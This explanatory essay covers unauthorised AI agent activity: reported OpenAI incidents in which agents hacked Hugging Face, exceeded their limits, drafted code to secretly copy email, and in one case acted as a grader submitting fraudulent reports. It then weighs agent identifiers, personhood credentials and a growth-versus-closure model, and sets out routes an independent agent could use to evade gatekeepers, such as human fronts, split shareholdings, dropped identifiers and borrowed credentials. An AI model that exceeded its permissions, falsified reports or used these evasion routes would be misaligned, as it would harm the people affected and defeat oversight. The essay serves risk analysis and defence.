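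California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, claims that the company acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. Inc. Russia reports that the state also says OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations and that most of the episodes had not been public. OpenAI replies that it has investigated thoroughly and strengthened its monitoring, and that the lawsuit singles out one company for a risk the whole industry faces. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported models hacking real systems during tests.

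The published cases cannot show how often unauthorised AI activity happens. OpenAI cautioned that a group of cases it disclosed in September was not meant to indicate frequency, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI now finds cases sooner. It says it has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. An incident on 6 October, in which an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports, appeared on the disclosure page within ten days. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another disclosure, on 18 November, about an agent that had written programs a few weeks earlier to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

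However, recent cases will always seem to have short delays, because those with long delays have not been found yet. Suppose ten incidents happen in October, and OpenAI finds five within a month and the other five after three months. A list compiled at the end of November would contain only the first five, and every delay on it would be under a month. It will take until well into 2027 to know whether detection really improved in the autumn of 2026.

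Outside researchers may help detect unauthorised AI activity. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI is giving four groups, including METR and Apollo Research, access to internal models and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

### Identifiers and "know your agent" schemes

For nine days in July, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. If the agents had carried a label naming OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted the company on the first day, perhaps before agents took over part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

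The AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues proposed labels of this kind in 2024. Each identifier would apply to one running copy of an AI system, much as a registration number applies to one aircraft. A website or a bank could use the identifier to look up what the system is, whether it has passed any safety certification, and whom to contact if it malfunctions. The company responsible for an agent could digitally sign its identifier to make it hard to forge.

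"Know your agent" schemes extend the idea to commerce, and borrow their name from the "know your customer" rules for banks. In outline, they work like this:

1. An identity company checks who built the agent and which person or firm it acts for.
2. It issues a signed credential that lists what the agent may do, such as spending up to $200 at clothes shops.
3. The agent presents the credential with each request.
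4. The shop checks the signature, the limits and whether anyone has cancelled the credential.

When people delegate access to agents, this could let a shop tell apart an owner's agent and a thief's, and let a bank cancel one agent's credential without closing the customer's account. The American banks that blocked outside agents in October lacked a reliable way to do either.

But an identifier only helps if it reaches the gatekeeper, and an agent that wants to pass as a person can leave it out. It may also go missing when the agent isn't trying to hide. For example, a developer might automatically add identifiers to everything its agents send through an approved internet connection, but requests sent another way would lack them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around OpenAI's controls on outgoing traffic and used real people's passwords, so their requests might well have arrived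 without an identifier and under someone else's name.

Identifiers can still help to find concealed agents indirectly, by ruling out agents that carry them. In the earlier example of a company with a million accounts, only about one alarm in 600 was correct, mostly because the test also flagged some 45,000 customers who were using their own agents. If nine in ten of those agents carried identifiers, the company could exclude them. The remaining alarms would come from about 4,500 undeclared customer agents, about 9,500 ordinary customers and the 90 independent agents, so about one in 157 would be correct.

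That is nearly four times better, but an investigator would still clear 156 accounts for every independent agent found. Most of the remaining false alarms would be people the test had mistaken for software, and identifiers for agents do not prevent those errors.

A gatekeeper could go further and refuse any software without an identifier. But it would first have to recognise that it was dealing with software, and it would turn away customers whose agents were home-made or built by small developers.

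### Proving that a customer is a person

Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler and colleagues described in 2024, let people prove that they are human. Software that poses as a person fails the check because it has no credential.

A person would go to a trusted issuer, such as a government office, and prove once that they are real and do not already have a credential from it. The issuer would put a secret on the person's phone. When a website asked for proof, the phone would use cryptography to show that it held a valid credential without revealing whose it was. The website could recognise a returning visitor, but two websites could not tell by comparing records that they had the same customer.

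Credentials are useful against large numbers of AI copies because each person can get only one. If GitHub allowed only one account per credential, the agent in AISI's tests could not have invented several supporters for its code without a different person's credential for each.

Like a passport check, though, the credential shows only that a person was involved at some point. Its owner might lend it to an agent, sell it or let software use the account afterwards. A thief might steal it from a phone, much as the agents in July used other people's passwords. The privacy protection also makes lending harder to trace, because the credential doesn't identify its owner to the website. Many people who let an agent shop for them would reasonably want it to use their credential, and their accounts would then look like those of an independent agent with a borrowed one.

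Credentials would therefore do more to limit how many accounts an agent could hold than to prevent it from holding any. Suppose people were willing to lend theirs for $20 a month. One account would cost less per month than running an agent for four hours at Bottleneck Labs' prices, but a thousand accounts on one site would cost $20,000 a month and involve a thousand people, any of whom might tell someone.

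## Whether money and hardware add up to power

An agent that borrowed a thousand people's credentials would have a thousand accounts but no say over what a town council does. Money and processors would not give it a say either. The agent could use them to acquire more of both indefinitely, and most people would never notice.

To gain power, an AI would have to turn money and hardware into control over events. Nobody seems to have seen an AI agent attempt this. The best available evidence comes from people whom banks and governments have tried to shut out, especially North Korea's hackers.

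### What money can buy

People who trust gatekeepers expect the accumulation to stall, partly because size attracts attention. A large order of chips is easier to notice than one rented server, and American law requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it.

Another argument is that nobody can simply buy authority. Ministers hold office because voters or a party put them there, surgeons get their licences from a medical board, and police officers obey their own commanders. Even property depends on authority, since a factory's owner can keep strangers out only if courts and police will help.

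An AI agent with $10 million might want a town to approve a data centre. It could buy the land through a company with a human owner on paper, but it couldn't buy the permit. It could, however, hire a lobbyist, advertise the jobs the data centre would bring, and buy a local firm that employs 200 voters. Ordinary businesses do all of these things legally. The agent would have no authority over the council, which could still refuse, but the spending would improve the odds of approval, possibly by enough to get the permit.

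Ownership is a harder case for people who trust gatekeepers to keep AI from gaining power. Whoever holds most of a company's voting shares can usually replace its directors, who can give orders to its staff. Investors routinely buy and sell this authority over people. It has limits, since employees can resign and a court can undo a fraudulent purchase. But an AI agent could acquire it through a willing human front, without winning an election or passing an exam.

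The agent might also avoid attention by splitting its operations among many small companies. Twenty companies that each held 1% of a business would not have to disclose their shares unless they had agreed to act together, in which case the law would treat them as one owner. Companies run by copies of one agent would probably be acting together, but a regulator would first have to discover the connection. Small operations are therefore easier to hide until they attempt something large. They then have to coordinate, which may leave evidence such as shared payments or helpers.

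### A simple model of growth and removal

Whether small operations ever get that far depends on how fast they multiply and how fast gatekeepers shut them down. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Each month, gatekeepers close a share d of the operations, and the survivors then grow by a share g. The total is multiplied each month by

(1 + g) × (1 − d)

It shrinks only if this is below 1, which means that d must be greater than g ÷ (1 + g). If survivors grow by 20% a month, gatekeepers have to close more than 16.7% a month:

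| Share closed each month | Monthly multiplier | What 100 operations become in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 252 |
| 16.7% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 28 |

Gatekeepers who miss three in four operations every month can still keep them from multiplying, as long as they close the average operation before it has paid for one replacement. At a monthly closure rate of 25%, the average operation pays for 0.6 of a replacement during its life, and at 10% it pays for 1.8.

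Slow detection can also be good enough if it catches every operation. OpenAI took about three months to discover that its model had used someone else's test coins. If gatekeepers closed every operation after three months, each operation would have paid for 0.6 of a replacement. But if operations grew by 40% a month, each would have paid for 1.2, and three months would be too long.

### When the rates change

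Real rates would change over time. At 20% growth a month with no closures, 100 operations would become about 70,000 in three years, but competition for the same customers or victims would probably slow growth long before then. Growth could also speed up if better models made each agent more profitable.

The closure rate might rise as the operations became more noticeable, as people who trust gatekeepers expect. It might also fall, because investigators have limited time. If a team can close only 20 operations a month and the number of survivors then grows by 20%, the total keeps shrinking if it starts below 120 and keeps growing if it starts above. After a month, 100 operations would become 96, and 150 would become 156. A team with fixed capacity therefore needs to act early, but that is when independent agents are rarest and a test for them produces the most false alarms.

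Closures may not be independent either. Suppose the 10% closure rate comes from a one-in-ten chance each month that gatekeepers find a flaw shared by every copy and close them all. The average outcome after a year is still about 2.5 times the starting number, but there is a 72% chance that nothing is left and a 28% chance that the total has grown almost ninefold. The average closure rate is therefore not enough to predict which of these will happen.

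Real values for the model are hard to find. An American team called the Scam Center Strike Force froze or seized more than $580 million in cryptocurrency between November 2025 and late February 2026, according to The Block's *US strike force freezes and seizes over $580 million in crypto* (2026). Officials say the investment scams it targets cost Americans nearly $10 billion a year. That is about $3 billion over the same period, so the team froze or seized roughly a fifth as much as the scammers took.

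That fifth doesn't measure the share of operations that closed, since a gang can lose a wallet and carry on, and some of the money may have come from older scams. But seizures also slow growth. If an operation takes in $100 and spends $80 on costs, it has $20 left to expand with, and losing a fifth of its income wipes that out. Seizures would therefore hurt AI agents with thin profit margins much more than they hurt a scam with low costs.

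### How much North Korea stole and kept

Sanctions over North Korea's nuclear weapons exclude it from most of the global financial system, but it has still become rich in cryptocurrency. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to state-backed hackers, who took $7.4 billion of the $12.8 billion total in 2026. These figures are estimates, and firms disagree. TRM's figures put thefts before 2026 at about $5.4 billion, while Chainalysis, another tracing firm, counted at least $6.75 billion, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.

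The amount stolen has varied widely from year to year. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* gives yearly totals of $1.65 billion in 2022, $660 million in 2023, $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. Most of the $7.4 billion stolen in 2026, up to the end of October, came from one theft. On 29 October, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within 20 minutes. Without that theft, the total would have been about $1 billion, half the previous year's.

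Five of North Korea's 100 thefts account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion stolen, so gatekeepers could have prevented most of the others without much reducing what the country gained. The growth model leaves out this concentration.

Some gatekeepers reacted quickly to the Binance theft. Tether froze $971 million of its stablecoins 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced that American authorities had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion by 23 November.

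This is good evidence that issuers can act within an hour when somebody reports an enormous theft, but much weaker evidence about an agent that earns its stablecoins from paying customers, because nobody would have a reason to report it to the issuer.

Most of the rest was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order from an Abu Dhabi court. The order covers assets held on exchanges but, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*, it cannot stop transfers from wallets the hackers control.

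Even so, the hackers had apparently cashed out very little of the money three weeks after the theft. The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed* (2026) cites the tracing firm Elliptic's estimate that $2.85 billion was frozen and about $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the theft. Elliptic had valued the stolen assets at $6.43 billion, which leaves more than $1.2 billion unexplained. Falling prices account for part of that gap, since the bitcoin taken directly from Binance had not moved but had lost about $270 million in value. A week later, AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reported that the launderers were getting closer to cashing out some of the money.

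Elliptic traced the stolen money through more than 27,000 wallets and about 90,000 transactions, so splitting it up did not hide where it came from. But investigators started from a known theft. Thousands of agents with separate legitimate customers would have no common theft to trace, so they might avoid looking like one large operation.

The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026) reports that Elliptic found the laundering clearly automated but had seen no sign of an AI agent making decisions. Elliptic rejected some people's suspicion that AI agents were laundering the money.

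Getting the money back takes much longer than freezing it. Jeong reports in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* that the first assets returned to Binance were worth $27.8 million, less than half of one percent of the theft. The American government has asked a court for ownership of another $1.1 billion. Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack* explains that Circle will issue replacement tokens if the court agrees. The delay matters to Binance, but a freeze alone stops the hackers from spending the money.

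### What North Korea could do with the money

In CNA's *How hacking became a key weapon for sanctions-hit North Korea*, the South Korean defence researcher Lee Ho-ryung estimates that the Binance theft equals about a sixth of North Korea's annual national income. The country exported about $420 million to $430 million of goods in 2025, so it would take nearly 15 years to earn as much from exports.

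Lee thinks stolen money pays for weapons parts that North Korea cannot make itself. The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* suggests that the hackers' revenue could fund nearly half of the country's banned weapons programmes. This is a rough guess, since the government does not publish its accounts. But if it is even partly right, the thefts have given North Korea power, because other governments have to plan around its missiles.

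The stolen crypto may also have improved North Korea's bargaining position. Adam Farrar, a Bloomberg Economics analyst, told The Korea Times that the funds, together with closer ties to Russia and China, give Kim Jong-un fewer reasons to compromise on nuclear weapons (*North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, 2026).

The effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of those ties. The Korea Times cites an estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. That income came from a government that chose to pay, and it is more than TRM's total for all the cryptocurrency thefts since 2017.

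North Korea has not been able to use its money to regain access to ordinary finance. It remains under sanctions and still needs other people to turn cryptocurrency into money that a parts supplier will accept. According to CNA, a multinational sanctions report from October 2025 found that North Korea used brokers in countries including China, Russia and Cambodia. The same report found that at least 15 Chinese banks had handled money from its thefts and remote workers, according to Prothom Alo. North Korea's money was therefore harder to use because most banks refused it, but a few exceptions were enough for the country to keep using it.

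The hackers also started with authority that an AI agent would lack. North Korea already had an army, weapons factories and officials who obeyed orders, so it could put money straight into a missile programme. An agent with the same $6 billion would have to find engineers, land and a government willing to let it build anything dangerous.

### Criminals without a state of their own

Prince Group, a business conglomerate based in Cambodia, shows how much a private organisation can gain and lose. American prosecutors charged its founder and chairman, Chen Zhi, with directing compounds where forced labourers ran cryptocurrency scams, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*. The United States also took custody of bitcoin that was worth about $15 billion when prosecutors announced the case in October 2025,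 more than the total TRM says North Korea has stolen.

If the charges are true, the group turned money into several kinds of power: it owned companies in many countries, controlled workers by force, bribed officials, and used political influence to protect itself. This would support the claim that money can buy influence over people who hold authority, although Chen could meet those officials in person.

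The protection ended in January 2026, when Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China. Self-custody did not protect the money either. Blockworks' *DOJ seeks forfeiture of more than $14B in bitcoin* reports that the 127,271 bitcoin had been in self-custody wallets that Chen controlled, so the American government must somehow have obtained the secret keys.

Silk Road, an online market that sold mainly illegal drugs for bitcoin, had less influence outside its own website. Its operator, Ross Ulbricht, could set rules, hold buyers' payments and expel dishonest sellers, which gave him some authority over thousands of strangers who did not know his name. The site opened in 2011, and the FBI arrested Ulbricht and closed it in October 2013.

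Ulbricht found it much harder to buy the use of force. Prosecutors alleged that he had paid for several murders over the internet, but they found no evidence that anyone had died, and one of the supposed killers was an undercover federal agent. He was never convicted of ordering a murder. An AI agent trying to hire violent people online would have the same difficulty knowing whom it was paying.

Police closed Silk Road, a large market, but its customers and sellers remained, and the trade continued. A successor opened about a month later and lasted a year. Closing an agent's server could have a similarly limited effect if another copy could still reach its customers and helpers and read its notes.

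State protection explains much of the difference between these cases. Foreign police can arrest a market operator or press a government to hand over a businessman, but they cannot enter Pyongyang and search the hackers' offices. North Korea's hackers can therefore fail repeatedly and try again. The country can also afford to train them for years, and South Korea's military estimates that the North's cyber force has about 8,400 people.

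But state protection did much less to secure the money. Tether and Circle froze North Korea's stablecoins as easily as they could have frozen anyone else's, and the hackers kept control of the bitcoin because it had no issuer and only they had the keys. Skill also mattered, since the group blamed for the Binance theft may have only about a dozen members, according to The Straits Times, and so a small team may have stolen billions of dollars before anyone could stop it.

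An independent AI agent might partly make up for its lack of state protection, because copies that survived a raid could try again, as North Korea's hackers do. But the copies would still need machines in places where others control the police and the electricity. The agent could look for a government willing to shelter it, but that government would then control the building its servers were in.
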